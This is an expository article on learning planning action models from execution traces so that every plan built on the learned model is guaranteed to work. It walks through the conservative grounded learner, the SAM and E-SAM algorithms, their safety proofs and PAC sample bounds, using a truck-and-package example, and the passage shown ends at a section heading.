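# Safe action model learning and the guarantees for plans built on learned models

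## Planning with an action model learned from traces

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. The program that searches for these sequences, the planner, needs an action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes. People usually write this model by hand, but a program can also learn it from records of past behaviour, and then the learner's mistakes end up in the plans. Safe action model learning is a family of methods that Stern and Juba (2017) introduced in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*. A safe learner allows an action in a given situation only if it can prove from the records that the action works there. Every plan found with such a model therefore executes as predicted, but the planner sometimes finds no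 plan for a problem that has one.

### States, actions and plans

Classical planning describes the world with facts that are either true or false. A fact that can change, such as "the truck is at A", is a fluent. A literal is a fluent or its negation, and a state assigns true or false to every fluent.

The running example has one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C. Seven fluents describe it: three for where the truck is, three for where the package is, and one for whether the package is on the truck. Seven yes-or-no facts have 128 combinations, but only twelve make physical sense (three positions for the truck times four for the package). An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can execute it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. The true model of the example, meaning the rules that the environment actually follows, has three actions.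 Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, set them out like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| move(?truck, ?from, ?to) | at(?truck, ?from) | at(?truck, ?to), not at(?truck, ?from) |
| load(?package, ?truck, ?place) | at(?truck, ?place), at(?package, ?place) | on(?package, ?truck), not at(?package, ?place) |
| unload(?package, ?truck, ?place) | at(?truck, ?place), on(?package, ?truck) | at(?package, ?place), not on(?package, ?truck) |

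The words with question marks are parameters, and an action with parameters is lifted. Replacing the parameters with named objects gives a grounded action, such as load(package, truck, B). Three places yield six grounded moves and a hundred places yield 9,900, while the lifted model stays the same size. The entries in the two right-hand columns are parameter-bound literals, meaning that their arguments are parameters of the action. Anyone reconstructing the preconditions of *move* has only four such literals to consider: at(?truck, ?from), at(?truck, ?to) and their negations.

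An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions. Executing it overwrites the literals that its effects contradict and leaves the rest alone:

s′ = (s \ {¬l : l ∈ eff(a)}) ∪ eff(a)

A plan is a sequence of grounded actions that starts in the initial state and ends in a state where the goal holds. Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. The shortest plan has four steps: move the truck from A to B, load the package, move the truck from B to C, and unload the package. A record of the plan's execution, containing the five states and the four actions between them, is called a trajectory or trace. Each step of a trajectory is a transition, which consists of the state before the action, the action itself, and the state after it.

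This way of writing actions goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave every operator a name with parameters, a precondition formula, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Facts on neither list stay unchanged. This convention got around the frame problem. An earlier system by Green treated planning as pure theorem proving and needed explicit axioms to establish, for instance, that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. In later usage, "STRIPS" mostly means the style of model, in which preconditions and effects are plain sets of literals.

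Planners commonly read such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues described its syntax in a 1998 manual, *PDDL*, and the first International Planning Competition used the language that year to run different planners on the same problems. PDDL can express much more than STRIPS, but most planners handle only the STRIPS part or a small extension of it, according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide from the Australian National University.

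### Why anyone learns the model

Writing an action model by hand is slow and error-prone. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, call it a bottleneck for the use of planning in the real world. Traces are often easier to get, since a human operator may have done the task for years or another program may have left logs. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) presents a method that needs only images of the states, with no record of which actions occurred. Work on safe learning began with much cleaner input. Juba and colleagues assume that every action has one fixed outcome and that the traces record every fluent in every state without errors. They consider this reasonable for video games, or for warehouses with many reliable sensors.

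In many settings, an agent with a wrong model can try its plan and, if an action fails, correct the model and plan again. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, depends on being able to do this. Stern and Juba consider settings where a failure has very serious consequences or where the agent lacks the computing power to replan after one. Their example is a team of nano-bots delivering a drug inside a human body. Such an agent cannot experiment, because an experimental action might fail, so it can learn only from existing traces.

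### How a learned model goes wrong

In the earlier example, the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package at C. Suppose the learned model lacks one precondition of *load*, that the truck must be at the loading location. A planner using this model can produce a plan that starts with load(package, truck, B) while the truck is still at A, then drives the truck straight to C and unloads the package. This plan reaches the goal in the model, but its first action fails in the real world because the truck and the package are in different towns.

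Suppose instead that the traces come from a period when the truck travelled only when loaded, and that the learned model requires the package to be on board for every grounded *move*. Under this model, the truck cannot drive from A to B to fetch anything. No plan fails in execution, but the planner reports that no plan exists, although the four-step plan would work. Stern and Juba's own learner makes this kind of mistake when it has little data. After a single trace, it allows each of the truck's moves only when the package is where it was when the truck made that move in the trace.

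Errors in the effects can be just as damaging. If *move* lacks the effect that the truck leaves its old town, the truck is in two towns in the model after one trip, and the planner may produce a plan that loads a package in either.

A planner that minimises plan length tends to return plans that work only because the model is missing a precondition. Deleting a precondition keeps every plan that works in the true model and can add others, so the shortest plan in the faulty model is never longer than the shortest real one. If the error creates a shortcut, the planner will take it. In the example, the impossible plan has three steps and the real one has four. Surplus preconditions only remove plans, so they never create a shortcut. Planners that accept any plan are less biased towards the impossible one, but the distance estimates that guide their search also favour states that look close to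 the goal.

A model can be right about nearly every state in a test sample and still produce plans that fail. Stern and colleagues point out that the states a plan passes through depend on the model that produced it, and that a planner can systematically end up in badly modelled states if the errors there make goals look easier to reach. The same thing happens when reinforcement learning optimises behaviour against a learned model. In their experiments on Childsnack, a benchmark domain about serving sandwiches to children, a learner called OffLAM found 86% of the precondition literals in the reference model, and 97% of those it learned were correct. One of the missing preconditions involved a named object that OffLAM could not represent, and every plan made with the model failed. *TempAMLSI* (2021), a paper on learning actions that take time, observes more generally that a single missing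 precondition or effect often leaves a learned model unable to solve problems.

### Consistent, safe and complete models

Three properties of a learned model recur in this literature. Let M* be the true model, M the learned one, and T(M) the set of transitions that M allows.

An action model M is consistent with a set of traces if, in every recorded transition, the action's preconditions in M hold in the state before, its effects in M hold in the state after, and no other literal changes.

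A learned model M is safe if T(M) ⊆ T(M*), where M* is the true model. This means that whenever M allows an action in a state, M* allows it there too, and both predict the same next state. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) calls this property "sound". A plan is sound if it executes and reaches its goal in the true model, and every plan found with a safe model is sound. The plan's first action is applicable in the world and leads to the state that M predicts, so the second action is applicable as well, and so on to the goal. "Safe" here means only that the prediction is right, so a safe plan can still do something that nobody wants.

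M is complete if T(M) ⊇ T(M*). A plan found with a complete model may fail, but if the planner searches exhaustively and finds no plan, none exists. A complete model may have to allow several outcomes for one action, because the traces may not determine which effects the action has.

Safety and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A model that forbids every action is safe, as Aineto and Scala note, and a model in which any action can lead from any state to any other is complete. Neither model is useful to a planner. To be useful, a safe model should allow as much as the traces justify, and a complete model should rule out as much as they justify.

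Many learners are guaranteed to return a model consistent with their traces, but consistency does not ensure that the model is trustworthy, however many traces there are. Juba and colleagues give the counterexample of a model in which every action has exactly the right effects and no preconditions. This model is consistent with any successful trace, because its effects are correct and it has no preconditions to violate. Yet it permits unloading a package that nobody ever loaded. Successful traces show where actions work but include no failures, so they can never contradict a model for allowing too much.

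Recorded failures help with this. Aineto and Scala also allow negative demonstrations, in which someone tried an action in a state and it did not execute. One failed attempt at *unload* is enough to rule out a version of it without preconditions, but it does not establish which precondition was missing, and other consistent models that are too permissive can remain. A learner that returns an arbitrary consistent model therefore gives no assurance that plans made with the model will work. The terms "soundness" and "completeness" can mislead here. FAMA, a learner that treats model learning as a planning problem, is proved to have both properties, but as Juba and colleagues explain, the proofs concern whether it finds a consistent model, so plans made with that model may still fail.

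Safety does not strictly imply consistency either. A model that allows no action in any state is safe, but it is inconsistent with every recorded transition. Juba and colleagues write that a safe model is consistent by definition. This is true of the models their learner returns, but it does not follow from the definition itself.

### Probably approximately correct learning

A safe learner guarantees that its plans work, but not that it can solve every problem, because any finite set of traces may omit some actions or show an action in too few different states to separate its real preconditions from coincidences. It can instead offer a statistical guarantee of a kind called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. For small numbers ε and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the traces, the learned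 model fails on at most a fraction ε of solvable problems. The result is "approximately" correct because the model may still fail on that fraction of future problems, and "probably" correct because a random sample of traces can be unrepresentative.

Safe learning needs a one-sided version of PAC learning, which ordinarily allows mistakes in either direction. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) defines this version for preconditions: the learned condition must never accept a state that the true one rejects, and it may wrongly reject at most a fraction ε of the states in which the action really occurs. So ε and δ limit only how often a planner using a safe model fails to solve a problem that it should have solved. The plans it does produce never fail as long as the assumptions about the environment and the traces hold, even if the training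 sample was unrepresentative. The literature calls the statistical part of this guarantee approximate completeness.

Lowering ε takes many more traces than lowering δ. For a version of the truck domain with two kinds of fluent, Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 traces suffice for ε = δ = 5%. By the same formula, dividing δ by 100 to gain confidence raises the requirement only to 416 traces, whereas dividing ε by 10 to cover rarer problems raises it to 3,236.

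The ε bound applies only to future problems that come from the same distribution as the training problems. If the traces come from a depot that has only shipped from A to B, the bound covers only shipments from A to B. If the depot starts serving C, plans made with a safe model still won't fail, but ε no longer bounds how many of the new orders will be left without a plan.

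## The first conservative learner: intersecting the observed states

Stern and Juba's 2017 learner turns recorded plans into a safe model using only intersections and unions of sets. In its task, which they call safe model-free planning, a program receives an initial state, a goal and a set of traces from the same environment, but no action model. It must return a plan that works when an agent executes it. The traces may have different initial states and goals. Every plan in them succeeded, so the program has no examples of failure, and it is not allowed to experiment to produce any.

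Stern and Juba use SAS+, a notation whose variables can take several values rather than only true or false. In the truck example, one variable is the truck's position, with values A, B and C, and the other is the package's position, with values A, B, C and "on truck". A state gives each variable one value, which yields exactly the twelve physically possible states. Preconditions and effects are sets of assignments such as truck = A. The twelve grounded actions are six moves, three loads and three unloads. The learner treats move(A, B) and move(B, C) as unrelated actions, so it learns nothing about one from observing the other.

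### Bounds on preconditions and effects

Take an action *a* and collect every recorded transition in which an agent executed it, each with a state *s* before and a state *s′* after. Because these executions succeeded, every real precondition of *a* held in each state *s*. An assignment that is absent from even one of those states cannot be a precondition. On the other hand, no number of successful executions can show that an assignment is a precondition, since *a* might require nothing at all. The real preconditions therefore lie between the empty set and the intersection of all the states in which someone took the action:

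∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

An assignment that holds after the action but did not hold before it must be an effect, because nothing except actions changes the state. An assignment that is missing from any state after the action cannot be an effect. So the real effects lie between the union of all observed changes and the intersection of all resulting states:

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

The learner takes the largest precondition set and the smallest effect set that these bounds allow, and leaves out every action that never occurs in the traces. An ordinary classical planner then uses the resulting model to search for a plan. Stern and Juba call the learner and planner together the conservative model-free planner.

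Juba and colleagues describe the same learner as a step-by-step procedure. Each action begins with every possible assignment as a precondition and with no effects. No state can satisfy these preconditions, which require the truck to be at both A and B, so an action stays unavailable until it appears in a trace. For each transition, the learner deletes the preconditions that did not hold in the state before the action and adds the changes as effects. Further traces can only widen the set of states in which the model allows an action, so plans found earlier remain valid.

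The bounds assume that every recorded action succeeded. If an attempt to load a package at A onto a truck at B had no effect, but the log lists it like any other action, the learner would delete the requirement that the truck be at A, and its model would no longer be safe.

The procedure learns preconditions with the elimination algorithm from Valiant's 1984 paper on learnability. That algorithm learns a conjunction, a condition in which several literals must all hold, by starting with every literal and deleting each one that is false in a positive example. An action's preconditions form such a conjunction, and the states in which an agent took the action are the positive examples. In the mid-1990s, Xuemei Wang used similar reasoning in planning to learn operators from observation and refine them through practice. Stern and Juba credit the bounds to Wang and to Walsh and Littman, whose 2008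 learner starts with optimistic assumptions about actions and corrects them after failures. Stern and Juba's own contribution was to learn without practice and to prove that the resulting plans work.

### Three traces of the truck

Juba and colleagues give three short traces for the truck example:

1. The truck and the package start at A. The truck drives to B and then to C, leaving the package behind.
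2. The truck and the package start at A. The truck loads the package and drives to B.
3. The truck starts at A and the package at B. The truck drives to B, loads the package, drives to C and unloads it.

The table shows the preconditions the learner holds after each trace. A dash means the action has not yet occurred, so the model does not allow it.

| Action | After trace 1 | After traces 1 and 2 | After all three |
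|---|---|---|---|
| move(A, B) | truck = A, package = A | truck = A | truck = A |
| move(B, C) | truck = B, package = A | truck = B, package = A | truck = B |
| load at A | – | truck = A, package = A | truck = A, package = A |
| load at B | – | – | truck = B, package = B |
| unload at C | – | – | truck = C, package = on truck |

After trace 1, the learner has seen each of the two moves once. For each move, it keeps the entire state before the move as the precondition, including the irrelevant position of the package. In trace 2, the truck drives from A to B again with the package on board. The two states before move(A, B) have only truck = A in common, so the learner drops the package condition. It does the same for move(B, C) after trace 3, in which the truck makes that trip with the package on board. The learner needs only one observation of each action to learn its effects, because each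 action changes something the first time it occurs.

The final model covers five of the twelve actions and has their preconditions and effects exactly right. It supports plans that appear in no trace. If the truck and the package are both at A and the package has to go to C, the planner can load the package as in trace 2, drive to B and then to C, and unload it as in trace 3. That plan is one step longer than necessary, because the truck could drive straight from A to C, but no trace contains that trip. If the truck starts at C and the package is at A, the planner finds no plan, because the truck never leaves C in the traces.

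The notation affects how quickly surplus conditions disappear. Suppose the learner used the seven true-or-false facts from the earlier description of the truck world and allowed negative preconditions. After traces 1 and 2, the states before move(A, B) would also share the literals "package not at B" and "package not at C". The learner would have to keep both as preconditions, which would rule out the move whenever the package was at B. Trace 3 would remove the first literal, but the second would remain until a trace showed the truck leaving A while the package was at C. In SAS+, a precondition can require a particular value but cannot exclude one, so two observations with the package in different positions are enough to remove any condition on its position.

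### Proof that the model is safe

Showing that the learned model is safe requires showing that whenever it allows an action *a* in a state *s*, the agent can really execute *a* in *s*, and the result is the state the model predicts.

Every real precondition of *a* held in all the recorded states before *a*, so the learner kept it. The learned model allows *a* only in states where everything the learner kept holds. If pre*(a) is the set of true preconditions and pre(a) is the learned set, then pre*(a) ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ s for any state s where the model allows *a*, so the agent can execute *a* there.

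If the learned model has the effect *x* = *v* for any variable *x*, then *x* changed to *v* in some trace, and only the action could have changed it. The true model therefore has the same effect, so both models give *x* the value *v* in the resulting state.

The harder case is an effect *x* = *v* that is in the true model but missing from the learned one. Under the true model, *x* had the value *v* after every recorded execution of *a*. If *x* had ever had a different value beforehand, the data would show the change and the learner would have added the effect. So *x* = *v* also held before every recorded execution, which makes it a learned precondition. The learned model therefore allows *a* only in states where *x* = *v* already holds, and the missing effect would change nothing in those states.

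If neither model has an effect on *x*, its value stays the same in both. The two models therefore agree on every variable.

Trace 1 shows how the learner could miss an effect. The package is at A before and after the truck drives from A to B, so the trace is consistent with the drive putting the package at A wherever it was before. The learned model omits this effect, but it also requires the package to be at A before the move, so its prediction would be right even if the effect were real. Trace 2 rules out the effect, since the package is on the truck after the move, and it also leads the learner to drop the precondition.

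Choosing the smallest effect set therefore does not change the model's predictions, because any further effect that the bounds permit is already among the learned preconditions. This means the model is conservative only in its preconditions.

Stern and Juba's published proof omits the case in which an action has no effect on a variable. It assumes that a variable without a learned effect had the same value throughout the recorded executions, which is false for the package in move(A, B) once the learner has seen trace 2. The theorem still holds, because the action doesn't change such a variable in either model.

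The agent passes through exactly the states that the model predicts, so a user can impose further requirements during planning, as Juba (2024) points out in *Action Model Learning Guarantees*. For example, if the truck must never carry the package through B, the user can have the planner reject every plan in which the model predicts that it will. The truck will then avoid carrying the package through B when it executes any of the remaining plans.

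### Why successes alone force pessimism

After trace 1, eight models of move(A, B) are consistent with the data. The preconditions can be any subset of truck = A and package = A, which gives four possibilities, and the effects may or may not include package = A. All eight models make the same prediction when the truck and the package are both at A. When the truck is at A but the package is at B, four of the models forbid the move, two allow it but predict that the package will jump to A, and two correctly predict that the package will stay at B. A learner that allowed the move in this state would be guessing which model is correct.

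Even after all three traces, the data fit a model in which move(A, B) takes the truck to B from anywhere. An agent that could risk a failure would test this model by trying the action with the truck at C. Stern and Juba rule out such experiments and write that they are therefore "forced to take a pessimistic approach".

Juba and colleagues argue that no learner can allow an action in more states than the conservative learner does without risking an unsafe model. Any additional state would violate one of the conservative learner's preconditions. That condition held every time someone executed the action, so some model consistent with the observations requires it, and that model may be the true one. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they concluded that any other learner must return either an unsafe model or a weaker one.

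This result is stated for every model that is safe and consistent with the traces, but the true model is both, and it usually allows more than the learned one. The argument shows only that no model that allows more can be proved safe from the traces. A learner that guessed the true model would solve more problems, and its plans would work, but only by luck. Aineto and Scala later computed the full set of consistent models, known as a version space.

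The proof of safety also relies on the assumption that every precondition is a conjunction of assignments. After traces 1 and 2, the learner allows move(A, B) with the package at B or C, although it has seen the move only with the package at A or on the truck. This is valid because no conjunction of assignments can be true in both observed states and false when the package is in either place. If the real precondition were "the package is at A or on the truck", the learner would be wrong and the move would fail. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Mordoch, Juba and Stern (2023) proved in *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* that, for planning with numbers, nobody can learn a safe model without assuming something about the preconditions and effects.

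The records must also label each transition with its action. Without these labels, as Juba explains, every recorded transition might be a separate action that works only in the exact state where it occurred. A safe learner could then do little more than repeat the transitions in its data.

### How many traces are enough

Stern and Juba measure how much the planner can solve using approximate completeness, which they define through an unknown probability distribution *D*. Each draw from *D* consists of an initial state, a goal and a trace that leads from the initial state to the goal. The learner receives the traces from *m* independent draws. The planner then receives the initial state and goal of a fresh draw, without its trace. Approximate completeness requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training traces, the planner solves this new problem with probability at least 1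 − ε.

*D* can be any distribution. The traces may come from an unknown planning program or a human expert, and an adversary may even choose the trace for each problem. The learner does not use the goals, but they matter for the criterion because they determine which problems the planner will receive.

Let |X| be the number of variables, |A| the number of actions and *d* the largest number of values that any variable can have. The theorem states that the following number of traces is sufficient:

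m ≥ (2 ln d)|A|/ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

The requirement grows linearly with the number of variables and slightly faster than linearly with the number of actions. The proof has to rule out two reasons the planner might fail on a new problem. The learner may never have observed a necessary action, or it may have observed the action in too few states and kept too many preconditions.

To deal with unseen actions, Stern and Juba call an action common if it appears in at least a fraction ε/(2|A|) of the traces that *D* generates. The uncommon actions can be ignored, because even all of them together appear in at most ε/2 of the traces. The probability that a particular common action is absent from all *m* training traces is at most

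(1 − ε/(2|A|))^m ≤ e^(−εm/(2|A|))

For the *m* in the theorem, this is at most δ/(2|A|). There are at most |A| common actions, so the probability of missing at least one of them is at most δ/2. This last step uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

The argument about surplus preconditions bounds the probability that the learner returns an inadequate model. A model is inadequate if, in more than ε/2 of the traces that *D* generates, it forbids a common action at a point where the trace takes it. The learner never returns a model that forbids a step in the training traces, so it can return a particular inadequate model only if none of the *m* training traces contains a step that model forbids. This has probability at most (1 − ε/2)^m. With *d* possible values for each variable, Stern and Juba count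 at most d^(|X||A|) ways to assign preconditions to all the actions. A union bound over the inadequate models again gives a probability of at most δ/2.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model contains every common action and is adequate. With probability at most ε/2, the new problem's hidden trace contains an uncommon action, and with probability at most ε/2, it takes a common action where the model forbids it. Otherwise, the hidden trace is a plan in the learned model, though the planner may find a different one.

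The count of d^(|X||A|) is slightly too low because it omits the possibility that an action has no condition on some variable. Each variable has d + 1 options per action, so replacing ln d with ln(d + 1) in the theorem corrects the bound.

The truck example has two variables, at most four values per variable and twelve actions. For ε = δ = 0.05, the original formula gives

(2 ln 4)(12)/0.05 · (2 + log₂ 480) ≈ 665.4 × 10.907 ≈ 7,258 traces

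The figure of 7,258 traces is large for a world with twelve states, especially since three traces were enough to learn five of the actions exactly. Part of the excess comes from combining both halves of the proof into one formula. If they are kept separate, the bound is 2,964 traces for unseen actions and, with the corrected count, 1,693 for surplus preconditions. The larger number is enough, and it is less than half of 7,258.

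Most of the remaining excess comes from allowing every possible distribution. With these numbers, an action counts as common even if it appears in only one trace in 480, and the bound has to cover a depot in which several actions are that rare. If each of the twelve actions appeared in at least a tenth of the traces, 59 traces would be enough to see all of them with the same confidence. The elimination argument is just as cautious, because it adds up the survival probabilities of all inadequate models as if no two could survive the same traces, although a single trace with the package in a new position rules out many of them at once. The theorem gives a number of traces that always suffices, but a typical depot may need far fewer. Stern and Juba did not test this, as their paper contains no experiments.

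Even so, bounds for problems of this kind rarely grow this slowly. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the output of an arbitrary finite-state machine from examples. An agent exploring an unknown environment may have to try exponentially many paths, even if a simple STRIPS model could describe it. Stern and Juba avoid these obstacles by restricting the model's form and accepting one that is good enough for most problems from *D*, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere.

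The guarantee depends on what produced the traces. If a planner with limited memory and time generated them, they contain only problems that planner could solve, and the theorem covers only such problems. Juba builds this dependence into a later version of the criterion, which requires that if the demonstrator reaches the goal in a share p* of problems, some way of acting in the learned model must succeed in a share of at least p* − ε.

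The bound becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. With a hundred places instead of three, the truck has 9,900 possible moves, there are 10,100 actions in total, and the package has 101 possible positions. For the same ε and δ, the formula gives about 38 million traces. The number grows because the learner has to discover the same rules of driving, loading and unloading separately for every place and every pair of places.

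## Learning actions with parameters: SAM

The conservative learner's model applies only to the objects in its traces. Suppose the traces come from Blocksworld, a benchmark in which a robot arm stacks blocks, with eight blocks. The arm can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or take it off one, which makes 128 grounded actions. A ninth block adds 34 more. None of these occurs in the traces, so under the model the arm can never touch the new block. Even the original 128 are no longer provably safe, because the traces don't show whether picking up block 3 depends on where block 9 is. To explain why they wanted a learner that works with parameters, Juba and colleagues mention that a model for eight blocks is no help with nine.

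The Safe Action Model (SAM) learning algorithm learns one set of preconditions and one set of effects for each lifted action. The older learner is called SGAM, with a G for "grounded". If the true model is also lifted, every observation of one grounded action is evidence about all the others with the same name, including those with objects not yet seen.

### Three inference rules

For each recorded action, SAM needs the action's binding, which assigns an object to each parameter. In move(truck, A, B), the binding assigns truck to ?truck, A to ?from and B to ?to. Substituting these objects into the parameter-bound literal at(?truck, ?from) gives the fact at(truck, A).

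More formally, let *b* map the action's parameters to objects, let *p* map each argument position of a literal to one of those parameters, and let *o* map each argument position to the object that ends up there. Then

o = b ∘ p

The learner observes *b* and *o*, and it wants to know *p*. Three rules connect an observed transition to the lifted action:

| Rule | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
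| 1. Not a precondition | A literal is false before the action. | No parameter-bound literal that the binding turns into it is a precondition. |
| 2. Not an effect | A literal is false after the action. | No parameter-bound literal that the binding turns into it is an effect. |
| 3. Must be an effect | A literal is false before the action and true after it. | At least one parameter-bound literal that the binding turns into it is an effect. |

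Each rule is the contrapositive of a condition in the definition of a consistent model. A model is consistent with the traces exactly when it obeys all three rules, so the rules capture everything the traces imply about preconditions and effects.

### The algorithm

Rule 3 establishes only that "at least one" parameter-bound literal is an effect. SAM removes this ambiguity by assuming injective binding, which means that the parameters of an action always stand for different objects. It then works as follows:

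1. List every lifted action that occurs in the traces.
2. Give each of them no effects, and all its parameter-bound literals as preconditions. This includes both every fluent and its negation, so no state satisfies the preconditions yet.
3. Go through all transitions in which someone executed the action, whatever the objects were. For each transition:
   - Substitute the objects into every remaining precondition. If the resulting literal was false before the action, delete the precondition (rule 1).
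   - Take every literal that was false before the action and true after it, replace its objects with the parameters they fill, and add the result to the effects (rule 3).
4. Return the preconditions and effects.

Rule 2 is unnecessary in SAM because the algorithm starts with no effects and adds only those that follow from rule 3. Each transition requires at most one check per parameter-bound literal, so the running time grows linearly with the number of transitions.

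The safety proof for the grounded learner carries over, with parameter-bound literals in place of assignments.

### What SAM learns from the truck traces

In trace 1, the truck drives from A to B and then to C. Before the first trip, it is at A and not at B, so SAM deletes two of the four parameter-bound literals of *move* from the preconditions, "not at(?truck, ?from)" and "at(?truck, ?to)". After the trip, the truck is at B and not at A, so SAM adds "at(?truck, ?to)" and "not at(?truck, ?from)" as effects. The second trip does not change the model.

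After this one trace, the grounded learner allowed only two of the six moves, and only with the package at A. SAM allows all six, wherever the package is. The *move* action has no parameter for a package, so a literal about the package's position can't be one of its preconditions.

Juba and colleagues describe the result as the real model of *move*. Strictly speaking, it has one precondition too many, that the truck is not already at ?to. This costs nothing, since a truck at one place is never at another. The same happens with *load* and *unload*. Trace 3 contains all three actions, and SAM can learn the whole domain from that trace alone:

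| Action | Learned preconditions (surplus ones in italics) | Learned effects |
|---|---|---|
| move | at(?truck, ?from), *not at(?truck, ?to)* | at(?truck, ?to), not at(?truck, ?from) |
| load | at(?truck, ?place), at(?package, ?place), *not on(?package, ?truck)* | on(?package, ?truck), not at(?package, ?place) |
| unload | at(?truck, ?place), on(?package, ?truck), *not at(?package, ?place)* | at(?package, ?place), not on(?package, ?truck) |

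In the twelve physically possible states, the surplus preconditions don't rule out any action that the true model allows. The grounded learner needs at least twelve transitions to learn all twelve actions, and it had learned five after all three traces. With those five, the planner found no plan when the truck started at C and the package at A. With SAM's model, the planner can send the truck from C to A, load the package and deliver it anywhere. The same model also works in a depot with a hundred places.

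Some surplus preconditions do rule out valid actions. For example, if the states also record which trucks are refrigerated, and only refrigerated trucks appear in the traces, SAM requires refrigeration for driving. It drops this precondition only after a trace includes an unrefrigerated truck being driven.

Generalising across objects also makes safety depend on a stronger assumption, that the designer has included fluents for every property of the objects that matters for an action. Suppose the road from A to C is closed to trucks, and no fluent records this. The grounded learner never allows move(A, C), because no successful trace can contain it. SAM allows it once the traces include a trip from A to B, and a plan that uses it fails. If the states include a fluent such as open(?from, ?to), SAM keeps it as a precondition, because it held on every recorded trip, and the plan avoids the closed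 road.

Violations are easier to notice in effects than in preconditions. If *move* changed a fact about an object that is not among its arguments, SAM would have no parameter to replace that object with, which would show that the lifted description is inadequate. Successful traces would not show that a kind of precondition is missing.

### Why the parameters must stand for different objects

If no two parameters share an object, the binding *b* has an inverse, which leads from each object back to the one parameter it fills. The learner can then solve the earlier equation for *p*:

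p = b⁻¹ ∘ o

When at(truck, B) becomes true during move(truck, A, B), the truck can only match ?truck and B can only match ?to, so the effect must be at(?truck, ?to). This inference assumes that each parameter is bound to a different object. The assumption always holds for actions with at most one parameter of each type, such as *load* and *unload*. For *move*, which has two place parameters, it excludes trips from A to A.

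Juba writes that the assumption usually holds. If a log names an action but omits its objects, the assumption also lets the learner recover them from the facts that changed, provided that every parameter appears in some effect.

Juba and colleagues use an abstract action with two parameters to show what goes wrong without the assumption. This version of their example uses buttons. Let press(?x, ?y) be an action on two buttons, and let lit(?x) mean that button ?x is lit. An agent has executed press(b1, b1) twice. The first time, b1 was dark and lit up. The second time, it was already lit and stayed lit.

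These two records rule out every precondition, since the action worked both when the button was dark and when it was lit. However, the effects could still be lit(?x), lit(?y) or both. If the agent executes press(b1, b2) while both buttons are dark, the records do not determine whether b1, b2 or both will light up. A safe model can allow *press* on two different buttons only if both are already lit, because then nothing changes in any of the three cases.

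A third record can show which literal is an effect. Suppose b1 is lit and b2 is dark, and press(b1, b2) changes nothing. By rule 2, lit(?y) cannot be an effect because b2 is still dark, so lit(?x) must be one. The basic SAM algorithm would learn no effect from this record, because it infers effects only from changes.

Someone who writes a planning domain by hand can avoid the problem by describing the actions differently, but a learner has to work with the domain it is given. Juba and colleagues therefore also developed a version that doesn't require the assumption.

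### Extended SAM

Extended SAM, or E-SAM, learns preconditions in the same way as SAM but represents knowledge about effects as a set of clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The first press of b1 produces the clause "lit(?x) is an effect or lit(?y) is an effect". The third record produces the single-entry clause "lit(?y) is not an effect".

The learner then simplifies the clauses by unit propagation. It treats each single-entry clause as a fact, deletes entries that contradict it from all other clauses, and repeats this until no new single-entry clauses appear. It also discards any clause that a shorter one makes redundant. In the example, only lit(?x) remains. Juba and colleagues prove that unit propagation finds every irreducible clause that follows from these rules, although it is too weak for many other logical problems. It works here because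 clauses from rule 3 contain only positive statements and each negative statement forms its own clause. The learning stage therefore runs in polynomial time.

If the traces lack the third record, the clause with two alternatives remains. PDDL cannot express an action that has one of two effects when nobody knows which. E-SAM gets around this by replacing the action with proxy actions, which are restricted versions of it whose outcome is certain. As Juba and colleagues explain in their workshop paper, it creates one proxy for every subset of the unresolved clauses:

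- For a clause in the subset, the proxy merges the parameters that appear in it. All the alternatives then concern the same object, so the effect is the same whichever of them is real.
- For a clause outside the subset, the proxy requires all the alternatives to hold beforehand. The real effect then changes nothing.

With only the first two records, *press* has one unresolved clause and therefore two proxies. The first, press(?x, ?x), has no preconditions and has the effect lit(?x). The second, press(?x, ?y), requires both buttons to be lit and has no effects. The planner uses both as ordinary actions, and the program then replaces each proxy in the plan with the original action.

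With *n* unresolved clauses there are 2ⁿ proxies, so ten clauses turn one action into 1,024. Juba and colleagues suggest that future work could avoid this by passing the learned knowledge to a conformant planner, which looks for plans that work despite uncertainty. This growth in proxies may rarely matter if the traces contain ordinary uses of the action, since a single press of two different dark buttons shows which of them lights up. The 2021 experiments do not test this, because they include only domains in which injective binding holds.

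The published procedure also has a gap. Suppose that *press* lights both buttons, and that there are only two records. In the first, press(b1, b1) lights b1. In the second, b1 is already lit, b2 is dark, and press(b1, b2) lights b2. The second record proves that lit(?y) is an effect. This makes the clause from the first record redundant, so the procedure discards it, although it was the only evidence that lit(?x) might also be an effect. The procedure also rules out lit(?x) as a precondition, because b1 was dark in the first record. The learned model therefore predicts that press(b3, b4), with both buttons dark, lights only b4, when it actually lights both.

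This is a counterexample to the theorem that E-SAM's model is safe. The learner can fix the problem by finding literals that are not preconditions and have not been proven to be either effects or non-effects, and requiring them to hold before the action. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for several agents that includes a check of this kind. Basic SAM does not have this problem, because under injective binding every observed change identifies its effect.

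### No provably safe model allows more

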